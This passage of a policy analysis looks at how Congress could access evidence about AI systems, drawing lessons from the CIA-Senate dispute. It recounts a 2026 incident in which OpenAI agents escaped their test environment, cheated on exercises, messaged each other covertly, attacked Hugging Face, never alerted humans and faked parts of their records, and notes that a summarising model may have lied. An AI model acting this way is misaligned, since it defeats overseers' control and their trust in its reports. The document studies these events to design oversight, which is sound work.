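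The CIA could have kept its documents on its own server while the committee's investigators wrote on a separate computer in the same building, run by the committee's security staff. CIA administrators would have had no reason to enter that computer, and a faulty search tool could not have indexed it. The investigators would have had to move material between two machines, and the CIA would have had to trust the committee with classified drafts. The CIA already did this to some extent, since the investigators moved sections of the report to the Senate's secure offices as they finished them. A separate computer would have prevented most of the dispute over the committee's drive, but not the one over the printed pages.

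The CIA could use access logs to trace which staffer had opened a file years earlier, but the committee could not see when CIA officers had entered its drive. It learned of the January search only because Brennan told Feinstein. She sent him twelve questions about who had ordered the search and how far it went, and he did not answer. In March 2014 the whole committee voted to ask for answers, according to a letter from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2014). If both sides had received the same log automatically, the committee would have had some of those answers within a day.

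Even with a shared log, both sides would still need to agree on who may investigate suspicious activity. At the CIA, the lawyer who ran the document review for the agency was also responsible for the network's security, and so investigated the suspected breach. The CIA board recommended splitting those jobs in future. It also recommended signed agreements on who owns and monitors such a network and how each side reports incidents, with a review every quarter. These changes are sensible, but the agency that Congress is examining would still run the investigation. A better rule would require the disputed files to be frozen and both sides to be notified at once, and would bar either side from searching the other's work until they agreed on a joint or outside investigator.

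Withdrawn documents are the easiest problem to fix. The committee keeps a numbered registry of the classified papers in its own safe, but the millions of pages on RDINet came without even an index, so staff had to notice for themselves when some disappeared. Each document should have had a number and an entry in a list that both sides kept. The CIA could still have recalled a document it had released by mistake, but it would have had to give notice and a reason, and leave a sealed copy in place until the two sides settled any objection.

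Such a list might also have settled the main question about the Panetta Review, which is whether the CIA ever released the drafts to the staff. When the IT officer searched the approved documents in January 2014, the drafts were not there. Their absence is consistent with both the CIA's account, that it had never released them, and Feinstein's, that the CIA had released them and later taken most of them back.

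## How evidence about AI systems reaches Congress

Most evidence about AI systems starts with private companies, whereas the CIA's interrogation cables were government records from the day officials wrote them. A company can keep its evidence, publish it or show it to an agency without telling Congress. Legislators who want to know whether a model is dangerous must therefore find out who holds the evidence before they can work out which rules cover it.

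### Who holds the evidence

Companies hold most of the evidence about AI systems. Testing a new model produces logs of what the model did, staff messages about the results, and draft reports that the company may or may not publish. The company also holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training that make the model work. Nobody can learn much by reading weights, so a legislator who wanted to examine the model itself would need a specialist to run it and report what happened.

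Two federal bodies see some of this material. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests models in cooperation with their developers. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA also examines unreleased models, more thoroughly than the public knew. VandeHei writes that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and compares the process to a secret regulatory regime. He does not name his sources for this, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) also describes a proposed licensing law as formalising what the administration already does.

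The National Security Act's reporting duties apply to the NSA, an intelligence agency, but not to CAISI. So a committee that wanted CAISI's test results would have to rely on its ordinary powers to request documents, issue subpoenas and control funding.

Outside evaluators are the third group that holds this evidence. They usually see only what a company agrees to show them, and the agreement may limit what they can repeat. Their role is about to grow. Hashim and colleagues reported that the SI Force, the White House's task force on superintelligence, has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If the companies choose and pay the auditors, Congress will need to know whether the full reports go to the government or only to the companies.

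### When officials can classify a company's information

Under President Obama's order on classification, officials may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. The information must also fall into one of the order's categories. AI evidence could fit several, including cryptology, technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities of important systems. The first condition is usually harder to meet.

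The order defines "control" as an agency's authority to regulate access to information it originates. An agency that persuades a company to keep quiet about a discovery does not gain that authority, even if the company does everything the agency asks.

Suppose a company has a log showing that a model broke out of its test environment. Officials ordinarily cannot classify the log while it exists only on the company's servers. The company may show it to any senator in an ordinary office rather than a SCIF, and the senator's aides don't need clearances to see it. The company may also refuse to show the log to anyone, unless a committee subpoenas it.

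If the company sends a copy to the NSA, the original remains unclassified. It is less clear whether the NSA could classify its copy, since the company produced the log and may still own it. The agency has a stronger case for classifying anything it writes itself, such as a memorandum comparing the log with intelligence about Chinese laboratories, because that would be the government's own product. The order also lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a secret that none reveals alone. The log could therefore be part of a Top Secret file at the agency while remaining an ordinary business record at the company.

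An agency may also withhold an unclassified copy from some legislators. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets from public release. Its exemptions do not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress, but the executive branch has long read this provision as covering only requests from committees, normally made through their chairs. Individual members who ask for a company's log may therefore get no more than the public would.

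A company's own work generally stays unclassified, but there are exceptions. If an agency pays a company to run a test, officials can classify the results because the company produced them for the government. Federal nuclear law treats data on the design of nuclear weapons as secret no matter who produces it, so a company that tests whether its model can help design a bomb may create secret data on its own computers. A 1951 law also lets the government impose secrecy on a private patent application, but it has no effect if the company does not apply for a patent.

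| Evidence | Can officials classify it? | Where Congress could ask |
|---|---|---|
| A log or test result that has never left the company | Ordinarily not | The company |
| A copy that the company gave to an agency | Unclear, if the company still owns the information | The company or the agency |
| An agency's own test report or analysis | Yes, if disclosure could damage national security | The agency |
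| Results that a company or evaluator produced for the government | Yes, on the same condition | The agency, or the contractor with the agency's permission |
| An outside evaluator's report for a company | Ordinarily not | The company or the evaluator |

Legislators are therefore sometimes better off asking the company. The agency's version may contain better analysis, but the agency restricts who can read it and where.

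### What legislators saw and asked for in 2026

Much of what legislators know about AI systems comes from what AI companies publish. In July 2026 Anthropic described two new cryptographic attacks that its researchers had found using a model called Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* explained that neither attack affected systems then in use. Any legislator could read about both attacks, as could any outside cryptographer who wanted to check them.

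Members of the intelligence committees can learn more. On June 11 Senator Mark Warner, the Senate committee's vice chairman, spoke publicly about what the NSA had told him about Mythos. In July the House committee also heard from people outside the government. Former officials told it that the agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Former officials can usefully describe a problem, but they cannot give a committee the companies' current logs or the agencies' current files.

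Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, and that by August lawmakers had criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy. A company and the White House can agree to keep a measure secret without classifying it. There may then be no classification marking or log of readers, and a committee may not know what to request.

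In September, Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer asked the administration to give all senators a classified briefing on how it tested frontier models before release and how it assessed severe risks, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). He complained that the testing framework was not public. He also asked what the government was doing to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and how it would defend hospitals, power grids, election systems and other services against attacks that used AI. His announcement gave no date for the briefing and did not name the officials who would attend, so it does not show whether the administration agreed to give one.

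The briefing would mainly have helped senators other than Schumer, who would have to vote on any new law. Schumer probably did not need it himself, because as a party leader he belongs to the Gang of Eight and sits on the Senate intelligence committee without a vote. But the briefing would have been a weak substitute for documents, since senators could not have compared what officials told them with the test results.

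In October, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, made a narrower request. They wrote to President Trump about his own use of chatbots, according to *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026). Press reports had said that in December 2025 he spent hours with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, and asked it how Venezuelans would react to the capture of Nicolás Maduro. American forces captured Maduro the following month.

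In a letter, Raskin and Garcia asked for a closed briefing by November 11 on how the White House kept records of staff's chatbot prompts and the responses. They also asked about contracts, cybersecurity, access to the data, and any past incidents of concern. They could not enforce the deadline because senior minority members cannot issue subpoenas on their own. The letter does not show whether the White House gave the briefing.

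They argued that the Presidential Records Act covers the president's questions and the chatbot's answers. Under that law, the public owns a president's official records. If they are right, the government owns the record of the conversation, and officials could classify it if it met the order's other conditions, even though the company may have a copy on its servers. The president could also claim executive privilege over it. Either step could make the record harder for Congress to obtain.

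Other agencies may not keep such records at all. Wilkinson reported that the National Archives has told them to keep AI results they rely on for decisions or official business, but each agency decides when a use counts as more than personal convenience. A committee investigating a decision a year later may find that the agency didn't keep the AI results used to make it.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

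The year's most serious known example began with private conversations. VandeHei reports that from the summer onwards, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because some intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

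VandeHei could not establish whether every company had complied, but two unnamed sources told Reuters that all three had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The Jerusalem Post carried the Reuters report as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Google had nearly stopped its work in November, and one source said Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

The public learned of the problem on Wednesday, December 2, when the NSA announced that AI companies had told it of "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some cryptographic systems in use (PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). The agency urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Eight large technology companies supported the call, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi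 and Kay, 2026). The same day, the NSA and two other government offices denied that there was an "immediate and widespread threat". The mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts unsure how worried to be.

On Saturday, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing models they had not released. The weaknesses did not affect the newer post-quantum standards. The companies had "promptly reported these weaknesses to the US government" and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

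The NSA had also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technical officer, told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). A foreign official could therefore vouch for the finding in public within days.

Public sources do not appear to show which members of Congress learned of the weaknesses, when, or in what form. The joint statement refers only to "the US government", and VandeHei's account of the months of secrecy mentions the administration, the NSA and CAISI but no legislators. These omissions are not evidence that Congress was uninformed, because the intelligence committees hold most of their meetings in private and an oral briefing of their leaders would leave no public record.

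It is also uncertain whether the law required anyone to tell the committees. The National Security Act applies to the executive branch, so the companies had no duty under it, and CAISI had none either. The NSA has a duty to report intelligence activities, but it could argue that it was receiving a warning about a flaw to protect American networks, which is security work. The committees could reasonably reply that a flaw in widely used encryption is also valuable to an agency that breaks codes, so they would need to know whether the NSA was using the flaw or only defending against it. The rules for Gang of Eight notice would apply only if the president had approved a covert action.

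Withholding the methods from most legislators is easy to defend. A senator can decide whether the government should regulate such research without knowing how an attack works, and a leaked method could harm anyone who had not yet changed their encryption. Omitting the dates is harder to justify to Congress, because without them outsiders cannot check whether the companies reported "promptly" or how long the NSA waited before warning hospitals and banks. A precise timeline might reveal to a rival something about how fast the models work, which is a reason to show it to Congress privately rather than publish it.

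Legislators would also need evidence from both the companies and intelligence agencies such as the NSA to judge the pause. The administration's reason for it depends partly on how likely China is to steal the work, which the intelligence agencies are best placed to assess. The companies, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argue that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The companies know best how close the models are to a practical attack. VandeHei wrote that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

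The difference between July and December also shows how much Congress depends on the companies and the executive branch for this evidence. In July Anthropic published its findings, which concerned a scheme not in use and a weakened cipher. The December findings concerned systems in use, so Anthropic went to the government first and published almost nothing technical. That was probably the right order. But it means the findings with the largest consequences for the public reached legislators by the less open route, if legislators learned of them at all before the announcement.

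The NSA may make this route permanent. The Jerusalem Post reported that the agency was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research at AI companies and let the agency see any significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science, and its attempt to control encryption programs in the 1990s failed.

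A first look would not by itself make a company's discovery classified, because the company would have made it independently. But researchers with clearances sign nondisclosure agreements covering the classified information they receive. If the NSA told them which systems a weakness affected, they could not discuss that information with a legislator as freely as their own results. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "who sees what when" should be the government's decision. In practice, the executive branch would decide unless Congress wrote rules that gave itself a role.

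### Legislators outside the intelligence committees

Many of the legislators most active on AI do not sit on an intelligence committee. Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on November 19. Its co-chairs are Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that they cited the July break-in at Hugging Face, an AI platform, by an OpenAI agent that had escaped its test environment.

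The caucus plans to have AI developers, independent experts and officials brief its members, including those who are not on the relevant committees. This could work well for unclassified evidence. A company that wanted to explain an incident could bring the logs to a caucus meeting and answer questions from both parties, with aides in the room. But a caucus is an informal group. It cannot subpoena a company that declines an invitation, and joining one does not give a member the right to read classified papers.

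Some of these legislators are already writing bills about the evidence. Beyer has published a draft SAFE AI Act with Representatives Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representative Lori Trahan has revised her FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues reported that all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

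These bills would send more company test results to an agency outside the intelligence community, where the committees that oversee commerce and science could ask for them. At present the evidence is moving toward the intelligence community. Jay Clayton, now the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the SI Force, and VandeHei thought the NSA's hidden role in AI safety had almost certainly influenced that choice. VandeHei also wrote that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the top models for dangerous abilities.

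If that arrangement lasts, a representative such as Beyer would have to apply to the House intelligence committee to read its copy of the NSA's assessment of a model. The committee could consult Clayton before deciding, and Beyer could not bring a personal aide cleared for SCI. He could still ask the company for its own test results, which it could share or withhold.

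## Which access rules would work for AI evidence

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Members of Congress from both parties questioned OpenAI about the attack that year, and a group of House members asked it to publish the agents' logs. OpenAI did not publish them, but it let three outside researchers read many of them in its offices. This was in effect a reading room, and what happened there helps show which of Congress's rules would suit AI evidence.

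### What OpenAI let METR read

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found and the terms they worked under.

On July 7 OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Roughly a third of the exercises were impossible to solve as intended, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 discovered that they could leave one another messages on a server that supplied them with software. By July 13 they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the exercises were scored. METR found no agent that had tried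 to alert a human.

The terms were as follows:

- The researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises. They planned on two, in late July, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August.
- OpenAI set the period they could study, June 26 to July 13. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request.
- The researchers received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.
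- They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. Nor could they query the main model in the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR could say whether it thought the removals mattered, and it said that they did not, except where the report noted otherwise.
- METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

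Under these terms, METR could not examine agents' use of unauthorised message boards since May or their compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. It also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the company's own investigation.

METR's most useful step was to check whether it had all the relevant transcripts. OpenAI first gave it about 285, which the company had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. The agents whose transcripts METR had been given wrote only a minority of the messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and put the share at roughly 30 per cent.

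OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set, and METR traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in it. This is strong evidence of completeness, because if the agents that sent 5 per cent of the messages had been missing, a sample of 100 would have shown one gap or none only about 4 per cent of the time. The fuller set also changed the findings, since METR learned only after receiving it that some agents had faked small parts of their own records.

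METR acknowledged that it depends on good relations with AI companies and that its report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It wrote that this concern affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

### How company evidence differs from an intelligence report

An agency that withholds a document can claim that the president has a constitutional right to control it. OpenAI can't make that claim, because the separation of powers gives companies no say over what Congress may know. It can still cite trade secrets, contracts and other people's privacy, and it can make a committee go to court to enforce a subpoena. OpenAI also has the same conflict of interest that the CIA had when it ran the Senate investigators' network, because the company holds the logs and is also under scrutiny.

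The secrets in AI evidence also differ from those in intelligence. Anyone who stole a model's weights could run the model without its maker's safeguards, so weights need very strong protection. But no legislator has a reason to read them, so the simplest rule is never to bring them to Congress.

A software flaw is dangerous until developers fix it and users install the fix. That may take days, or years for widely used encryption, but the danger usually ends, whereas an informant's name may need protection for life.

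Trade secrets mainly need protection from competitors. OpenAI removed details from METR's public report about how it had trained and used the main model, and it limited METR to thirty word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report to the company had contained more than 100. A competitor might learn something from the other excerpts, but a senator reading them in a secure committee room would do OpenAI no commercial harm.

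The logs of a break-in also contain the victim's secrets. The agents found working Hugging Face credentials and downloaded private datasets, so the transcripts may include passwords and other people's data. Even if OpenAI were willing to release a log, Hugging Face and its users might not want strangers to read it.

Some evidence is also nearly useless without equipment to analyze it. METR's transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, each about three-quarters of a word. Even if each transcript were only a million tokens long, one person would need about 65,000 hours to read all 1,300 transcripts. METR therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading. At METR's request, OpenAI raised METR's usage limit for the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

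This created a new problem, because about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found that the model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading, and could not rule out that it had lied. A committee that used the same tool would be relying on a model that took part in the attack to summarise the evidence.

### Two rules that already cover company papers

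The intelligence committees can already keep an unclassified company record confidential. Rule 10(F) of the House Intelligence Committee covers information that the committee receives through a subpoena or a request, unless it becomes part of the record at an open hearing. If the information is sensitive or confidential, the chair may, after consulting the senior minority member, treat it as received in executive session, which bars members and staff from disclosing it. The full committee can decide otherwise.

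Rule 10(F) imposes a duty of silence but little else. The committee's registry lists only classified papers from the executive branch, and its record of outside readers and its rules on storage and removal cover only classified information. The committee could therefore hold a company's log without giving it a registry number or recording which outsiders had seen it.

The application procedure in Rule 14(C) and the House's limits on access to the intelligence committee's papers both cover classified information. To read an unclassified company log, a representative who isn't on the committee could rely on the general House rule that gives every member access to committee records. On that reading, which seems untested, the representative has a better claim to read OpenAI's logs in the committee's rooms than to read an agency's report there. The committee might reply that its ban on disclosing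 executive session material also covers outside members, but a committee's rules cannot override those of the House.

In the Senate, a company record can become "committee sensitive" under Rule 9.3, printed in the Congressional Record. One way is for the chair and vice chair to designate it, so leaders of both parties must agree. In the House, the chair only has to consult.

A company might find the Senate's label less reassuring than the House's. Rule 9.7(b) lets committee members and aides share classified papers with other senators without prior approval. It also covers committee sensitive information and recipients in the executive branch. Recipients need no clearance if the information is unclassified, which makes it much easier to get expert help from a colleague's office. But a log OpenAI gave to the committee could also reach an agency that regulates OpenAI or buys from it.

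Both rules apply only to the intelligence committees. Most of the known requests about the break-in came from elsewhere in Congress, so the members who made them would have to rely on their own committees' rules or negotiate terms with the company.

### A verdict on each rule

The verdicts below are judgements. They draw on the procedures and disputes already described, and no committee has adopted them as a set.

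| Rule | Purpose | Does AI evidence need it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure room | Prevent theft and eavesdropping | Yes for unfixed flaws, live passwords and attack methods; seldom for test results | Adapt |
| Registry and reader log | Show what the committee holds and who has read it | Yes | Keep, and extend to unclassified records |
| Notes kept on site | Stop secrets from leaving in summary | Only for a short list of details | Adapt |
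| Staff need-to-know | Limit readers to people whose work requires it | Yes, but those people include engineers | Adapt |
| Votes on non-committee members' requests | Protect sources and the agencies' trust | Rarely | Drop for most records |
| Consultation with the originator | Learn what harm a disclosure could do | Yes, but the originator may be under investigation | Adapt |
| Limits to a few leaders | Protect operations in progress | Only while a serious flaw remains unfixed | Drop, with one short exception |
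| Read-and-return | Prevent extra copies | Yes for the model, no for records of what it did | Drop for records |

Most company records do not need a SCIF, because a locked committee office with computers cut off from the internet would protect trade secrets well enough. Descriptions of unfixed flaws should go in the SCIF even if they are not classified, because a thief could use them at once.

Either room would need computers inside it running a capable AI model, because staff could not get through 1,300 long transcripts without one. An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, would let staff analyze the transcripts without sending them to OpenAI or one of its competitors.

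Read-and-return works badly for evidence about an incident. An intelligence report is a finished document when an official takes it back, but a company that takes back a log still has the systems that produced it and may delete or overwrite records in the ordinary course of business. On July 6, the day before the ExploitGym runs began, OpenAI moved its agents to a fresh copy of the software server, with good reason, because agents had gained administrator access to the old one. OpenAI says the move erased all the messages on the earlier board, which were also evidence.

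The case for keeping the model itself at the company is stronger. Investigators can query it there under supervision, and moving it would add a serious risk of theft for little benefit.

The committee's registry should list every company record it receives, classified or not. For digital files, each entry should include a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that would almost certainly change if anyone altered even a single character. The hash would settle any later argument about whether the committee or the company had changed the file. It could not show that a log was accurate when it arrived. METR, for example, thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on July 20, but could not rule it out.

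A demand to preserve records should come before any of this. Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reported that fifteen state attorneys general sent OpenAI such a demand within about two weeks of the company's first public account of the incident. The demand covered notes that an agent had left for itself about escaping its controls.

The committee should keep the reader log to itself. If a company could see which transcripts an investigator had opened, it would know where the inquiry was heading. The Justice Department could learn the same about members of Congress when it logged their searches of the Epstein files.

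A reader should be able to take notes away once the committee's security staff have checked them for passwords, unfixed flaws and a few agreed trade secrets. The check should take no more than a day or two. OpenAI was fairly relaxed about what METR's researchers could take away. The morning after their first visit ended, it sent them their unfinished draft and some supporting material so that they could keep writing elsewhere.

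The need-to-know rule still makes sense for staff, but a clearance has no legal purpose when the record is unclassified, and the limit on cleared aides in members' offices need not apply. A signed confidentiality agreement and a check for financial ties would be more useful than a clearance, since an engineer with shares in a rival company is a bigger threat to a trade secret than one who has never applied for a clearance. Both intelligence committees already count consultants as staff, which gives them a way to bring in specialists.

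**Access for members outside the committee.** The House committee votes on other members' requests to read its classified material, partly to keep the trust of agencies that volunteer their secrets. Companies volunteer some evidence too, and they might send less if any member could read it. But that risk is a weaker reason to require a vote than the need to protect an informant, and a committee can subpoena a company without provoking a dispute between branches of government. Any member who signs the confidentiality terms should therefore be able to read most company records unless the committee votes to refuse. Records that reveal unfixed flaws or working passwords could stay under the present rule, with a deadline for the committee's answer.

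Consultation is worth keeping because a company often knows which line of a log would help an attacker. The company should have a few days to object in writing to specific items, but it should not have a veto. It does not need to know which member is asking. When the records describe harm to someone else, as they do here, the committee should also consult the victim.

Limiting access to a few leaders is justifiable only for evidence of an unfixed flaw that attackers could use immediately. The limit should end when the fix is out or after perhaps 90 days, whichever comes first, and any extension should require a vote of the whole committee. The 180-day renewals for covert action notices would be a bad model, because the president alone can repeat them indefinitely.

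### The Hugging Face logs under three arrangements

Legislators began with modest requests. On July 31, Republican Andy Ogles and Democrat Delia Ramirez, who lead a House homeland security subcommittee, wrote to ask for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). On August 10, Rep. Greg Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, led dozens of members in asking OpenAI to release the logs publicly and answer a list of questions by August 24.

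OpenAI answered a week late and without the logs, pointing to its own presentation and blog post, METR's report and technical accounts from two other companies. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Rep. Greg Casar called this insufficient. He objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was not public release, and that OpenAI had not said whether it had told any government agency about the incident. According to Casar, Anthropic received a similar letter about its own security lapses and also replied without releasing logs.

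In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who leads a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI. He asked the company to answer 16 questions and hand over records by October 1, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. California's attorney general went further the same month and issued a subpoena, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026).

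**Committee custody.** If the House intelligence committee wanted the logs, its chair could subpoena them after consulting the senior minority member, or the full committee could vote to do so. The committee could demand logs from the weeks that METR had not been able to study, keep the files, and compare them with the records of the next incident. Its lawyers could also question OpenAI's engineers under oath, which would be a real gain because METR had to accept several important points on OpenAI's word, such as that the transcripts were unredacted. An engineer could bring two personal lawyers to a deposition, but the rules bar lawyers for anyone else, apparently including the company.

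One drawback is that the committee oversees intelligence agencies, and a company's failed safety test does not clearly fall within its jurisdiction. The chair must approve any investigation and can end it at will, so the inquiry would depend on the chair's interest. In the Senate committee, five members can ask either the chair or the vice chair to authorise an investigation, which gives the minority a way to start one. The committee would also be storing stolen passwords and attack methods in the Capitol, and would have to build the equipment to search them. If OpenAI fought the subpoena, the logs might arrive long after Congress had voted on the relevant bills.

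**Holder custody.** The great advantage of reading at the company is speed, as METR's visit shows. The researchers reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 and started work that evening, eight days after the company first acknowledged its part in the break-in. They published four weeks later. A subpoena probably would not have produced 1,300 transcripts so quickly.

However, legislators should not accept METR's terms unchanged. A committee could hardly let the company it was investigating choose the dates, help write the questions and edit the report. It would need to set the scope itself, have OpenAI freeze a complete copy of the records before the first visit, and write its notes on a computer the company did not run. It should also insist on drawing its own random sample to test for gaps. If METR had settled for the first 285 transcripts, it would have missed most of the activity and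 the faked records.

If the holder kept custody of the evidence, the committee would have nothing to reread after its visit, so this arrangement is good for starting an investigation but poor for finishing one.

Opening the transcripts to all 535 members would help, even though few would spend a day reading them, because any member who doubted a committee's account could check the disputed passage or send an aide to do it. The two parties' rival memoranda on the Carter Page applications did so much damage partly because hardly anyone could check them against the applications.

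Casar asked for publication to everyone, which goes further than access for members. The best argument for publication is that outsiders find things. Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator from Connecticut, told OpenAI in a letter that researchers had discovered nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers had not needed the company's permission to look. If more people had been able to read the logs, they would probably have found more.

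But the full logs contain attack methods that work and other people's private data, and nobody can recall them once they are public. Releasing an edited version would be safer. The committee, rather than OpenAI, would decide what to remove, and any member could read the full text in the committee's rooms. Editing 1,300 transcripts would be slow, so the committee could start with the few dozen that matter most and give any member the right to ask for others.

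The most workable arrangement for this incident would be a quick first reading at OpenAI, after which the committee would keep a permanent copy of the frozen records and the model would stay where it was. Any member who signed the access terms could read the copy.

### Proposals for outside review, and objections to them

METR published its view of what a proper investigation should involve on July 28, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes two parts. The first would establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agents reasoned, and whether they colluded or would have done something worse. The second would look for the causes, including whether a particular training run encouraged the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's remedies would work.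 METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner.

By that standard, the August investigation was one of the narrower ones. Six of its seven questions resembled those in METR's proposal. The investigation did not cover whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have caused worse harm in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The question about training may matter most to a legislator deciding whether to regulate it.

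Blumenthal argued that the case showed the need for mandatory independent auditing of the kind his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require. He complained that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit, and he asked whether METR and Redwood had received unrestricted logs for the whole operation, which they had not.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* similarly suggested that companies voluntarily give neutral investigators the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has after a plane crash, and let them decide what to publish. If companies would not, the commenter added, a law could compel them once an incident passed a set level of severity. The comparison is a good one because crash investigations are meant to prevent future crashes, and the airline cannot edit the report.

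Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, preferred to go through the executive branch. He called on OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). The agencies have more technical staff than any committee, so they would probably understand the logs better. But Congress would then have to ask an agency for the evidence, and the agency might classify its own assessment.

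OpenAI replied to the senators that it had already conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report. That is more than many companies would have done. But OpenAI wrote the report itself, and METR neither saw it before publication nor checked its claims.

METR thought the exercise had set an excellent precedent. Its concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators is a good reason not to attack the first company to open its files. But it is also a reason to make access compulsory, since a company that must admit investigators gains nothing by punishing them for being candid.

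A company that expects to be compelled to show investigators its logs may keep fewer of them, or ask its lawyers to supervise every internal inquiry so that it can claim legal privilege over the results. Blumenthal was already worried that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, would leave less of its reasoning for anyone to inspect. A law on access would therefore also need to specify what developers must record and how long they must keep it.
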